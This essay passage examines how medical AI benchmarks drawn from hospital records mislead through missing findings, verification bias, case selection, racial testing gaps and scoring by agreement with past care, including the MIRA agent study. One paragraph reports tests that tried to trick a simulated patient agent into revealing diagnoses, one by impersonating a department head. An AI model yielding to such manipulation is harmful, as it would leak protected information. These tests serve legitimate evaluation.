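Doctors also leave out symptoms that patients have. *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test* compares questionnaire answers with medical records for patients in England whose family doctor offered them a test for hidden blood in the stool. Patients reported a median of five symptoms, and doctors recorded a median of one. Part of this gap probably arises because the questionnaire prompted patients to mention symptoms they never told the doctor about. But films of UK consultations show that doctors also leave out symptoms they have been told about. According to *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, they almost always wrote down "pain" but less often "discomfort", and tended to omit vague or long-winded descriptions.

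The omissions therefore make patients look more typical than they were. In *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer*, medical charts included 75% of the pain that patients reported in a survey, but only 4% to 36% of each other symptom studied. Notes that a symptom was absent can be rarer still. *The gap between guidelines and clinical practice in cancer-related fatigue management* reviews studies that searched records for notes saying a patient was not fatigued and found none.

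Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, calls this problem "hidden missingness" and distinguishes a "strong no", based on plenty of information, from a "weak no", based on little. In a study of 79,354 people with diabetes, patients had between 2 and 1,437 contacts from which their medical history could be established. "No depression" means much less for a patient with two contacts than for one with hundreds. Even a long file can give a weak no if doctors often miss the condition. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* lists a Dutch study in which family doctors' records showed anxiety in only 16.5% of the patients who had it according to a structured interview.

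### When the blank itself is a clue

Data are usually not missing at random from hospital files, because staff ask more questions and order more tests when they are worried. Whether a finding or test appears in the file is therefore evidence about the patient. This pattern, called informative missingness, makes the gaps harder to handle than random ones would be.

In *Added value of CRP to clinical features when assessing appendicitis in children*, Blok, Nikkels and colleagues (2022) studied 1,076 Dutch children with acute abdominal pain whose family doctor had ordered a C-reactive protein (CRP) test, which measures inflammation. They coded each child's findings as present, absent or not recorded. Seventy of the children had appendicitis. The percentages below, calculated from the study's counts, are the share of children in each group who had appendicitis.

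| Finding | Doctor noted it as present | Doctor noted it as absent | Doctor noted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea or vomiting | 12.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Signs of irritation of the abdominal lining | 20.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Raised temperature | 15.0% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Reduced bowel sounds | 12.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Tenderness in the lower right abdomen | 10.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

For four of the five findings, appendicitis was slightly rarer when the doctor wrote nothing than when the doctor wrote that the finding was absent. The differences could be due to chance, but they make sense, because a doctor who writes "no vomiting" may be considering appendicitis, while one who has already settled on constipation may not record whether the patient vomited.

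In this group, reading blanks as "no" did little harm overall. A statistical model built that way from symptoms and signs had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.82 when the researchers estimated the missing values instead. But "no" could still be wrong for individual children. Of the 70 with appendicitis, 16 had no entry for nausea or vomiting. Among the other 54, 85% had felt sick or vomited, so if the 16 were similar, "no" would be false for about 14 of them.

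For blood tests, the pattern can be much stronger. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,039 stays on the general wards of a Korean hospital. The researchers, several of whom work for a medical AI company, tested VC-MAES, a commercial model that estimates the risk that a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care within six hours. Lactate results were missing for more than 80% of the patients who stayed stable but only 7% of those who got worse. Another model, which used vital signs and age, improved from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.849 when the researchers added whether laboratory tests had been ordered, but not the results. The presence of an order helped predict which patients would get worse, just as the timing of orders was informative in the Boston records that Agniel and colleagues studied.

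### Filling the gaps with typical values

VC-MAES normally fills a gap with the patient's last result or, if there is none, a normal value, which gave an AUROC of 0.918. The AUROC fell to 0.883 when the researchers instead used values close to the average of tested patients who had the same outcome. This should have made prediction easier, because the invented values depended on what later happened to the patient. A more elaborate method, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, lowered the AUROC to 0.827.

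The likely reason is that the stable patients who had a lactate test were the ones staff had worried about. Using their results to fill in for patients who had not been tested made stable patients look sicker than they were. The average risk score of the stable patients rose from 7.7 to 10.6, while that of the patients who got worse barely changed. Some of the fall may also have come from the model having been trained on data with normal values in the gaps.

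Filling a gap in a diagnostic test case with a typical value can also reveal the diagnosis. If the invented woman's doctors never measured her CRP, a researcher might use a median from the Dutch children, which was 42 mg/L with appendicitis and 5 mg/L without it. Entering 42 would make the case easier, because the number comes from the diagnosis that the AI system is supposed to work out, while entering 5 would add false evidence against appendicitis. Even 42 may be wrong, since 13% of the children with appendicitis had a CRP below 10 mg/L.

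Leaving a missing finding blank avoids inventing evidence. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment* describes a program for assessing children whose poor vision may come from the brain. It stores normal and abnormal findings separately and counts a missing examination neither for nor against a diagnosis. But its developers could not tell why an examination was missing, because the old records didn't consistently give the reason.

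A model can also learn to use the fact that a result is missing as a predictor, but this works only while doctors' testing habits stay the same. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) demonstrated this with 20,000 simulated patients. When doctors' decisions to test reflected risks that were not in the model's data, a model that included indicators for missing results had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model with complete data. When the same model was applied to patients whose results were missing at random, its AUROC fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. A hospital could change testing habits by adopting the model, if doctors began ordering the test because they knew the model used it.

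### Patients who never had the confirming test

Patients can also be missing from a study entirely, often because nobody established what was wrong with them. If the patients who had the confirming test differ from those who didn't, the study has verification bias.

Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with abdominal pain, and 100 of them have a disease that only a scan can confirm. An AI system later reads their records. It flags 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. Without any input from the AI, doctors had scanned 90% of the patients it flags and 20% of the others. The rates differ because the AI relies on the same signs that lead doctors to order scans.

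| | Disease, scanned | Disease, not scanned | No disease, scanned | No disease, not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 72 | 8 | 81 | 9 |
| AI does not flag the patient | 4 | 16 | 162 | 648 |

The researchers know the true diagnosis only for the 319 patients who were scanned. Among these, the AI detected the disease in 72 of the 76 who had it, an apparent sensitivity of 95%, and correctly ruled it out in 162 of the 243 who didn't, an apparent specificity of 67%. Most of the patients the AI judged healthy were never scanned, whether or not they had the disease, so the sensitivity is too high and the specificity too low.

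A benchmark can contain this error even if no one calculates a specificity. If its makers include only patients with a confirmed disease, they will be left with the 76 in the scanned columns and will report that the AI finds 95% of cases.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes devised a way to estimate what the missing scans would have shown. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the proportion with the disease among the patients who had the confirming test and applies it to those who didn't. Here the researchers do this separately for flagged and unflagged patients. Of the scanned patients whom the AI flagged, 72 of 153 had the disease. Applied to all 170 flagged patients, this gives 80. Of the scanned patients it didn't flag, 4 of 166 had the disease, which gives 20 among all 830. Then:

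corrected sensitivity = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

corrected specificity = (830 − 20) ÷ [(830 − 20) + (170 − 80)] = 90%

Both figures are now right, but only because the example meets the method's main assumption. Among patients with the same AI result, those who had the scan must be as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. Doctors' choices work against this, since they order scans for the patients who worry them most. Suppose they saw that some unflagged patients looked grey and sweaty but didn't record it, and so scanned 12 rather than 4 of the 20 patients whose disease the AI missed. If the total number of scans stayed the same, the method would estimate 60 missed patients and a sensitivity of 57%. The uncorrected figure of 86% would be closer to the truth.

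Researchers can partly allow for this if the file records the reasons for scanning. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) mentions a variant of the correction that takes account of other recorded findings, but no variant can adjust for a sign that nobody recorded.

Cronin and Vickers' main concern is that the corrected estimate may depend on a handful of patients. In the example, the scanned group included four patients the AI missed. If chance had put only two there, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, and with six it would be 73%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the confirming test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected values ran from 0.577 to 0.860. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test in which a single missed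 case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%.

A related problem arises when doctors confirm some diagnoses by a strong method and others by a weak one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an X-ray of the blood vessels, the standard test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. The Dutch appendicitis study had a similar mix of operations, scans and observation. If a child's mild appendicitis cleared up on its own, doctors may have recorded that the child never had it.

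### How benchmark builders choose cases

Researchers need cases with an answer they can score, which is the main reason they exclude patients with several diagnoses or none.

The benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an example of this selection. The researchers listed diseases that appear in two sets of medical exam questions and searched MIMIC-IV for admissions with matching billing codes. They kept an admission only if one of these diseases came first in the discharge diagnosis and no other disease on the list appeared in it. They also removed diseases with ten or fewer admissions and took at most 100 admissions for each of the rest. This left 2,176 admissions covering 42 diseases.

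DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, had an average accuracy of 53.6% across the diseases in these cases. The cases were still difficult after selection, and four clinicians who tried a small sample diagnosed 23.5% correctly. But the model's average gives a disease with a dozen admissions as much weight as one with 100, so it doesn't measure the share of a hospital's patients the model would diagnose correctly.

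A benchmark that uses only admitted patients leaves out a large group. In MIMIC-IV, 46.8% of emergency department visits by Black and White patients between 2011 and 2019 ended in admission, excluding psychiatric cases. The visits that didn't end in admission include most of the harmless complaints and some of the missed diseases. If the invented woman had gone home on Monday with a diagnosis of food poisoning, she would enter such a benchmark only on Wednesday, when her perforated appendix was much easier to recognize.

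Requiring a complete work-up has a similar effect. Hager and colleagues excluded patients without an abdominal scan, which left those whose doctors were worried enough to order one. In the Dutch study, only 265 of the 1,076 children had an entry for every finding, and appendicitis was more common among those 265 than among the rest. Williams warns that choosing patients with complete records inevitably favours sicker people, because they see doctors more often.

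The mix of patients also determines how far a doctor can trust a positive answer. In the worked example, 80 of the 170 patients the AI flagged had the disease, or 47%. If benchmark builders chose 500 patients with the disease and 500 without it, 89% of the patients the same AI flagged would have the disease. In a clinic where 1% of patients had the disease, the figure would be 7%.

Finally, every MIMIC-IV case comes from one teaching hospital, with its own patients, equipment and testing habits. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate diagnostic AI, warns that models can look reliable on past data from one place but fail at other sites or with other kinds of patients.

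### Patients whose disease is recorded as health

A benchmark can be unfair to a group of patients even if its makers never look at race or sex. If doctors test one group less often, they will miss more of its disease, and the records will show the undiagnosed patients as healthy.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, looked for such differences in MIMIC-IV and at a hospital in Michigan. They paired Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage urgency. These are the Boston results:

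| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin test | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Admission to hospital | 37.7% | 35.0% |

The Michigan results were similar. The gaps were small, and Black patients were more likely to have the troponin test, which detects heart damage. The study can't show why doctors ordered different tests or which group received the right number of them. But developers often label untested patients as free of the disease when they train a model, so even small differences in testing can affect what it learns.

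Missed diagnoses can also distort a test of a finished system, because when the AI finds a disease that doctors missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. A developer who adjusts the system to reduce those false alarms would make it miss more real disease in the group that doctors already under-test.

Restricting a benchmark to admitted patients can hide such differences. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, analysed 3.7 million hospital visits in four US states, all of which ended with a non-specific diagnosis such as abdominal pain or fainting. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, the odds of having a related scan or other investigation were 26% lower for Black patients than for White patients, after adjustment for insurance, local income and hospital. If half of the White patients had the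 test, about 43% of comparable Black patients would have it. Among admitted patients, there was no difference.

Ellenbogen and colleagues point out that White patients may have had too many tests, since none of these tests led to a specific diagnosis. Another possibility is that Black patients had too few, in which case some left with an undiagnosed disease. The records don't show which explanation is right, because the untested patients are the ones whose diagnosis is uncertain.

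The selection also changes which patients are in the benchmark. Chang and colleagues studied emergency visits in Boston. Before they matched the patients, Black patients made up 27% of the visits but only 21% of the resulting admissions.

### Rare diseases in ordinary records

Most tests of AI on rare diseases use curated cases, in which someone has already picked out the relevant findings. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary hospital notes instead. The researchers sampled 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients and used an LLM to search their notes for diseases in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. They avoided billing codes because more than half of Orphanet's entries have no direct equivalent in the ICD. The search flagged 223 patients. Four medical students checked each mention, and the researchers kept those that at least three accepted, which left 145 patients with 120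 different rare diseases.

The LLM also extracted each patient's symptoms and other findings from the discharge summary. It found an average of 128, which can be more than ten times as many as in the curated collections. The models then had to use these findings to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best of the five open models, Llama 3.3 from 2024, included the recorded disease among its ten 40% of the time and put it first 20% of the time. Eiz AlDin and colleagues report that the top-ten results were about 35% lower than those in an earlier study that used billing codes to identify rare diseases.

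Newer models would probably do better, but the contrast with curated cases is useful. In a published case report of a rare disease, nearly every finding is there because it helps explain the diagnosis. A hospital file also records the patient's bad knee, the side effects of their tablets and a rash that went away, and a doctor has to work out which findings belong together.

The benchmark may also be unrealistically hard. A rare disease can appear in the notes because a doctor diagnosed it 20 years ago. If that patient came to hospital with a broken hip, most of the 128 findings might concern the hip, and no doctor could infer the rare disease from them. The models also received no laboratory values or scans. The cases they got wrong tended to share fewer findings with Orphanet's description of the disease, as we would expect if some files contained little evidence of it.

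Even this messier benchmark includes only patients whose rare disease someone had recognized and written down. It leaves out people whose disease doctors never identified, although a diagnostic system could help those people most.

### How far a filtered score reaches

Filtering is still reasonable when the aim is to compare models or test whether a system can recognize a disease from good evidence. A clear answer makes the scoring fairer, and a system that fails on well-documented cases is unlikely to succeed on poorly documented ones. But the result applies only to patients who would have passed the same filters, and a doctor can't identify those patients when they arrive, because whether someone has one clear diagnosis and a complete work-up is known only at the end of the stay.

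Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 90% of the patients who pass the filters, and these patients are a fifth of everyone who arrives at the emergency department. If it correctly diagnoses half of the others, its accuracy across all patients would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, but the benchmark measures only the 90%. Researchers could report how many patients they excluded and why, which would give the 0.2, but they can't calculate the 50% without reliable diagnoses for the excluded patients.

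## Agreement with past care as a measure of quality

An AI agent that handles a whole emergency visit orders tests, prescribes drugs and decides whether to admit the patient, so researchers need to score these decisions as well as its final diagnosis. The hospital record is a convenient standard because it lists what the doctors did for the same patient, but a match shows only that the agent did what those doctors did. A match is a sign of good care if the doctors treated the patient well, no other choice would have been as good, and the record includes everything they did.

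### Three standards that can conflict

A hypothetical 40-year-old man had appendicitis in 2010, and his appendix had not burst. The surgeon gave him a dose of antibiotics before the operation, and ward staff continued them for five days afterwards. A 2020 guideline recommends the single dose before the operation for patients like him and advises against antibiotics afterwards. When two AI systems read his file now, System A prescribes the five extra days and System B doesn't.

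| | Matches the record | Follows the guideline | Helps the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | No | He recovered on this treatment |
| System B | No | Yes | Nobody knows |

For most such patients System B is probably right, since the guideline rests on good evidence and needless antibiotics have side effects. But if the man also takes drugs that suppress his immune system after a kidney transplant, the extra days of antibiotics may have protected him from an infection. System A's answer would then have been better for him, even though it breaks the guideline.

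In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol raises this problem about AI systems that follow guidelines very closely. Guidelines are meant for the vast majority of patients and don't account for an individual's fears, past experiences or costs. Many also rely more on expert opinion than on evidence.

### How MIRA was tested

In the most ambitious test of this kind so far, a German team led by Jakob Kather ran an agent called MIRA on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. The study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The cases cover eight diseases: appendicitis (148 cases), gallbladder inflammation (129), blood clots in the lung (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) and pancreatic cancer (23).

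MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a second LLM, the patient agent, which has the history of the present illness and a list of the patient's home medications. It can then request an examination, tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit the patient. If the hospital never did a test, MIRA gets a message that the result is not available. It can choose from more than 85,000 options, nearly all of them entries in a catalogue of procedures. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have since surpassed, and diagnosed 88.9% of all cases correctly.

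Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same patient agent and tools. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, and the other had four doctors in specialist training and two specialists. In each group, one physician handled each case.

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.7% |
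| Recorded blood values requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Recorded home drugs written down | 95.2% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 80–81% | 46% | 44% |

The Decoder gives 71.1% for the mixed group's diagnoses, but the case-by-case counts in the study's supplement give 71.7%. The same counts confirm the 78.1% figure.

The second and third rows of the table measure agreement with the record, and the last measures agreement with guidelines. No row measures whether patients benefited, because no patient received the treatments that MIRA or the physicians chose.

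Kather and colleagues say that the recorded tests are only one of several valid ways to reach a diagnosis. Some blood values are in the file because they belong to a standard panel, and a hospital may choose ultrasound over CT because of the equipment or staff it has. They used current guidelines for treatment of the acute illness because some of the recorded care dates from 2008 and many hospitals have their own rules about which drug to use.

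By the supplement's counts, painkillers account for about three fifths of MIRA's large lead over the board-certified physicians in guideline adherence. In appendicitis, 92% of MIRA's plans and 24% of the physicians' plans met the standard for painkillers. The guideline text given to the LLM judge on that point was a single word, "Analgetics", and a physician who left painkillers to the nurses or the ward would fail. The gaps were smaller for decisions with more at stake. Physicians followed the guidelines on antibiotics for gallbladder inflammation more often than MIRA did (82% against 71%), and those on blood thinners for lung clots less often (87% against 97%).

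### Objections to the discharge diagnosis

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the team's replies, in which they argued over each use of the record. Referee 1 first objected that the discharge diagnoses used as correct answers may rest on information nobody had in the emergency department. The referee asked for a panel of emergency physicians to agree on a diagnosis for some cases using only what was known when the patient arrived.

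Kather and colleagues replied that they had chosen cases based on both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis. They also had 90 cases reviewed by one board-certified physician, who agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all of them.

That makes gross errors in the labels unlikely, although with 90 cases an error rate of up to about 4% could still have gone undetected. The check differs somewhat from the one the referee proposed, because it used one reviewer instead of a panel, and this reviewer saw the test results as well as the history. The selection rule also leaves out patients whose doctors started with a completely different diagnosis.

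### Objections to the simulated patient

Referee 2 objected that the patient agent takes its story from a discharge summary and therefore acts as a "perfect historian" who describes symptoms more clearly and logically than a real patient would.

The team tested the patient agent in 933 conversations. It never gave away the diagnosis, though in 31 it mentioned tests from before the visit, which a real patient might also do. Another 880 attempts to trick it into naming a disease all failed, including some in which the questioner claimed to be a head of department. When the researchers rephrased a doctor's question, a physician found the new answer consistent with the old one in 99.4% of comparisons. Evaluators judged only 22% to 43% of the patient agent's statements relevant to the diagnosis, depending on the disease and the evaluator.

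These checks show only that the patient agent doesn't name the disease and sticks to its source. If a junior doctor left out the shellfish and the late period, as in the invented woman's summary, a faithful patient agent will leave them out too. Zhu and colleagues found in their audit that text written after the fact can raise a model's accuracy even when the text never names the disease.

Kather and colleagues also pointed out that real histories are shaped by doctors' questions, that there is no accepted measure of how coherent patients are, and that any advantage was the same for MIRA and the physicians. The last point is the strongest, because it would keep the comparison fair even if all the scores were too high. However, it holds only if a tidy written history helps a physician as much as it helps an LLM.

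The team also changed the patient agent's behaviour in six ways, for example by making it anxious, convinced that it was healthy or able to speak only French, and told the referee that MIRA's performance had not suffered. In the supplement, however, accuracy on the 80 cases in this experiment was 94% with the normal patient agent and between 84% and 92% with the altered ones. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but accuracy fell with all six changes, and 80 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

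Referee 2 eventually accepted that the team had done what it could with simulations, but noted that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation. Other researchers have adopted the design. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's pair of agents and again draws some of its cases from MIMIC-IV.

### Objections to the choice of cases

Referee 3 wrote that the team had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, although ambiguity is common in real medicine. Kather and colleagues denied this, saying they had dropped 26 of the 600 cases that physicians reviewed, and only because essential evidence was missing from the MIMIC-IV database. For instance, some patients with pneumonia had arrived with a chest X-ray from another hospital, and the database doesn't include those X-rays.

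But the cases were more heavily selected than 26 of 600 suggests, because the 600 had already passed an automatic filter. The team also excluded stays in which the diagnosis emerged only days later. The reviewing physicians knew the recorded diagnosis and asked whether a doctor could have reached it from the first day's information. Patients with vague complaints could pass this test, and the team says that many patients had several other illnesses, but the test excluded anyone whose illness stayed unexplained.

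Every patient in the 574 cases was admitted to the hospital, so agreement with the record can't show whether an AI makes good decisions about admission. An agent that admitted everyone would match the record perfectly. After two referees raised this, the team wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and lung clots. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but it also wrongly admitted 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

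### Objections to the extra blood tests

MIRA requested about half of the blood values in the record, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The first version of the study presented MIRA's higher rate as a strength. Referee 2 saw it as a possible weakness because extra tests cost money and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. The referee also wrote that an agent that is more accurate only because it tests more is "not necessarily intelligent".

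The team replied that the figures count single values, such as sodium or haemoglobin. In a typical case, MIRA requested seven more of the recorded values than the board-certified physician did, which is closer to ordering a slightly larger panel than to searching for rare diseases. MIRA still requested far fewer values than the hospital had measured. Some of the physicians' low score may reflect the software, because they had to pick values one at a time from a list of about 250, whereas at work they could order a whole panel with one click.

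The physicians, however, requested more scans than MIRA, both those in the record and those that weren't. The team therefore argued that MIRA's extra tests were cheap and mostly harmless. It toned down its claims and proposed adding a second agent to monitor costs. This satisfied Referee 2, although the study did not measure what the extra tests would have cost or whether they would have helped patients.

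Both sides were arguing about the same measure, the degree of agreement with past care. It cannot show whether an agent that requests more of the recorded tests is thorough or wasteful, or whether the hospital's standard panel was large.

### The disputed medication figure

In the second round, Referee 1 noted that the board-certified physicians diverged from the recorded medication "in 11.5% of decisions", even when the scoring gave them full credit for writing "continue home medications". Either several treatments were acceptable, which would make the record a poor standard, or the simulation gave the physicians too little information.

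The referee's 11.5% looks like a misreading. In the published supplement, these physicians wrote down only 12.5% of the recorded home drugs with that credit, and less than 1% without it. The 11.5% is so close to 12.5% that it was probably the share that matched the record, which would mean the physicians departed from the record in almost nine cases out of ten. The team's reply discusses the mismatch but doesn't correct the number.

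The large gap arose mostly because the physicians didn't write out the list of home drugs. If they had preferred other treatments, they would have listed other drugs, but 98.9% of the home drugs they did write down were in the record. Kather and colleagues attribute the omissions to how emergency doctors work, dealing with the urgent problem first and often leaving the full list to the ward, a nurse or a pharmacist. One study they cite found that a good medication history takes a median of 24 minutes. The patient agent had the same list for everyone, so the team thinks a lack of information is an unlikely cause.

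The team moved this result to the supplement and now describes it as a measure of how complete the paperwork is, not of clinical skill. That is a fair use of the record, because a list of the drugs someone already takes is either complete or not. Agreement with the record is therefore much more informative here than it is for the choice of a new treatment, though the recorded list can also have gaps.

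### What the referees left open

By the last round the referees had no further requests, though Referee 2 still called the reliance on past records from a single hospital an inherent limitation. Referee 1 had asked for several thousand more cases. The team declined to add them, and Referee 1 then asked it to warn readers that GPT-4o's training data might have included MIMIC-IV. The team considers this unlikely because of the database's access rules, but added that the scores could be an upper bound. It also declined a proposal to have a clinician act as the hospital and supply plausible results for tests that nobody had done.

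A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's drug orders for 56 patients and found no dangerous interactions or doses unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. This is a better test of safety than agreement with the record, because a drug can match the record and still be dangerous. But an expert's judgment that the orders looked safe doesn't show that patients would have done well on them.

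### The outcome nobody saw

To find out whether patients would have done well, a researcher needs to know what happens after each choice, but a hospital record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If the man with appendicitis recovered after five days of antibiotics, a researcher can't tell from his file whether he would have recovered without them. Likewise, in the version of the invented woman's story where she went home at noon on Monday, her record can't show how she would have done in the hospital.

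Doctors don't choose treatments at random, so we usually get the wrong answer if we judge the AI only by the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends.

Suppose a hospital treated 200 patients with the same infection, 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones. Doctors gave a certain drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
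| Mild | Drug | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Mild | No drug | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Severe | Drug | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Severe | No drug | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Overall, 156 of the 200 patients recovered, or 78%. An AI system recommends the drug for everyone. Of the 100 patients who had it, 74 recovered. This lower rate makes the AI's advice seem worse than what the doctors did because 80 of those 100 patients were severely ill, whereas the advice would apply to equal numbers of mild and severe cases.

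### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each patient more heavily the less likely they were to get the treatment they got. Let Xᵢ be what the file says about patient i, Aᵢ the treatment the patient received, and Yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Let π(Xᵢ) be the treatment the AI would choose, and p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) the probability that this hospital gives treatment Aᵢ to such a patient. With n patients, the estimated recovery rate under the AI's advice is:

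V = (1/n) × Σ [ 1(Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)) × Yᵢ ÷ p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ]

The term 1(Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)) equals 1 if the doctors did what the AI recommends and 0 if they didn't, so only the first kind of patient counts. In the example, a mild case had a 20% chance of getting the drug, so each one who got it stands for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 patients. Each severe case who got it stands for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Then:

V = (18 × 5 + 56 × 1.25) ÷ 200 = (90 + 70) ÷ 200 = 80%

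With the AI's advice, the recovery rate is now slightly higher than the doctors' 78%, but the advice agrees with the record for only half of the patients. A system that copied the doctors exactly would score 100% for agreement and leave recovery at 78%.

The method depends on two conditions. The first is that comparable patients received each treatment. If no mild case had been given the drug, p would be zero and the records would contain no evidence of how it affects mild cases. A very small p is nearly as bad. If only one of the 100 mild cases had received the drug, that patient would count as all 100, and the estimate would be 85% if they recovered and 35% if they didn't.

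When the decision is whether to admit a patient, MIRA's cases do not meet this condition. The hospital admitted every patient, so no weighting of the cases could estimate how any of them would have done at home.

The second condition is that the file records every reason for the treatment decision that also affects the outcome. Suppose the doctors withheld the drug from 20 severe cases because those patients were very frail, but nobody wrote that down. Suppose also that the drug does nothing for these patients, and half of them recover either way. If everyone got the drug, 90 mild and 66 severe cases would recover, which is 78%, the same as before. The apparent gain of two percentage points came entirely from frailty that the formula didn't account for.

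This second condition is harder to meet with hospital files. A researcher can count how many mild cases got the drug, but can't check for a reason that is missing from the notes.

### Judging heart-attack tests by what came later

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used later outcomes in a way that relies less on complete notes. They studied which patients emergency doctors test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, so doctors should reserve them for patients with a reasonable chance of a blocked artery.

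The researchers trained a machine learning model to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time of the visit, then looked for patients whose doctors had made decisions that didn't match the predicted risk. A mismatch alone doesn't show that the doctor was wrong, since the doctor may have seen something that wasn't in the model's data, so the researchers also checked what happened to the patients afterward.

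When doctors tested patients whom the model rated low-risk, the tests seldom led to treatment. High-risk patients who were not tested had no test results to check, but many of them went on to have serious heart problems or die. The doctors had therefore tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. This seems to be partly because they gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

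The researchers compared groups of patients and based each patient's risk on what was known beforehand. This differs from outcome bias, in which a reviewer condemns a single decision because it ended badly.

However, the doctors might have left some high-risk patients untested for good reasons that they didn't record, such as frailty that ruled out treatment. Those patients would then do badly whether or not anyone tested them. To address this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived on emergency shifts with high and low testing rates. Patients don't choose their shift, so the two groups should be about equally frail. High-risk patients were less likely to die if they arrived on a high-testing shift. For low-risk patients, more testing brought no clear benefit.

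The comparison assumes that the shifts differed mainly in how much they tested, rather than in other ways such as staff experience. It also gives an average effect, so it can't identify which untested patients a test would have saved. But it is direct evidence against treating those doctors' orders as the correct answers. An AI system graded on agreement with those orders would have lost points for skipping the wasted tests and for ordering the missing ones.

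## Study designs that reduce these faults

Researchers can reduce most of these faults by changing how they run the test. The easiest changes require only different notes or one more run of the model, while the hardest require thousands of new patients. No single design addresses every fault, so a good study usually combines several.

### Freezing the record

Researchers freeze a record by keeping only what the file contained at a chosen moment, in the wording it had then. For the invented woman with appendicitis, a file frozen just after 22:00 on Monday would include the physician's note but not Thursday's summary. The main obstacle is getting access to notes that staff wrote during the visit, which MIMIC-IV does not include.

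Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, got such notes directly from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, describes the method in more detail. They randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department within a two-week period and were admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The journal version, in *Science*, reports on 76 cases.

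The researchers used the file as it stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to the ward or intensive care. At each point, two experienced internal medicine physicians and two 2024 OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, read the same text and each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A program had put all the lists into the same format, which hid their origin well. Asked to guess whether a human or an AI had written a list, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

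The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Across 76 cases, o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission. Newer models have replaced o1, so these scores don't show what AI can do now.

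Freezing the records removes the hindsight that enters when someone writes up a case after learning the diagnosis. These records were also private, so o1 is unlikely to have seen them in training. But they still contain the treating doctors' suspicions. The emergency notes included a section on the physician's reasoning, and the admission notes included an assessment and plan, which often names the likely disease. Even the triage data had a field for a presumptive diagnosis. The physicians in the study saw the same clues, so the comparison is fair, but o1's 81.6% partly reflects the treating doctors' work.

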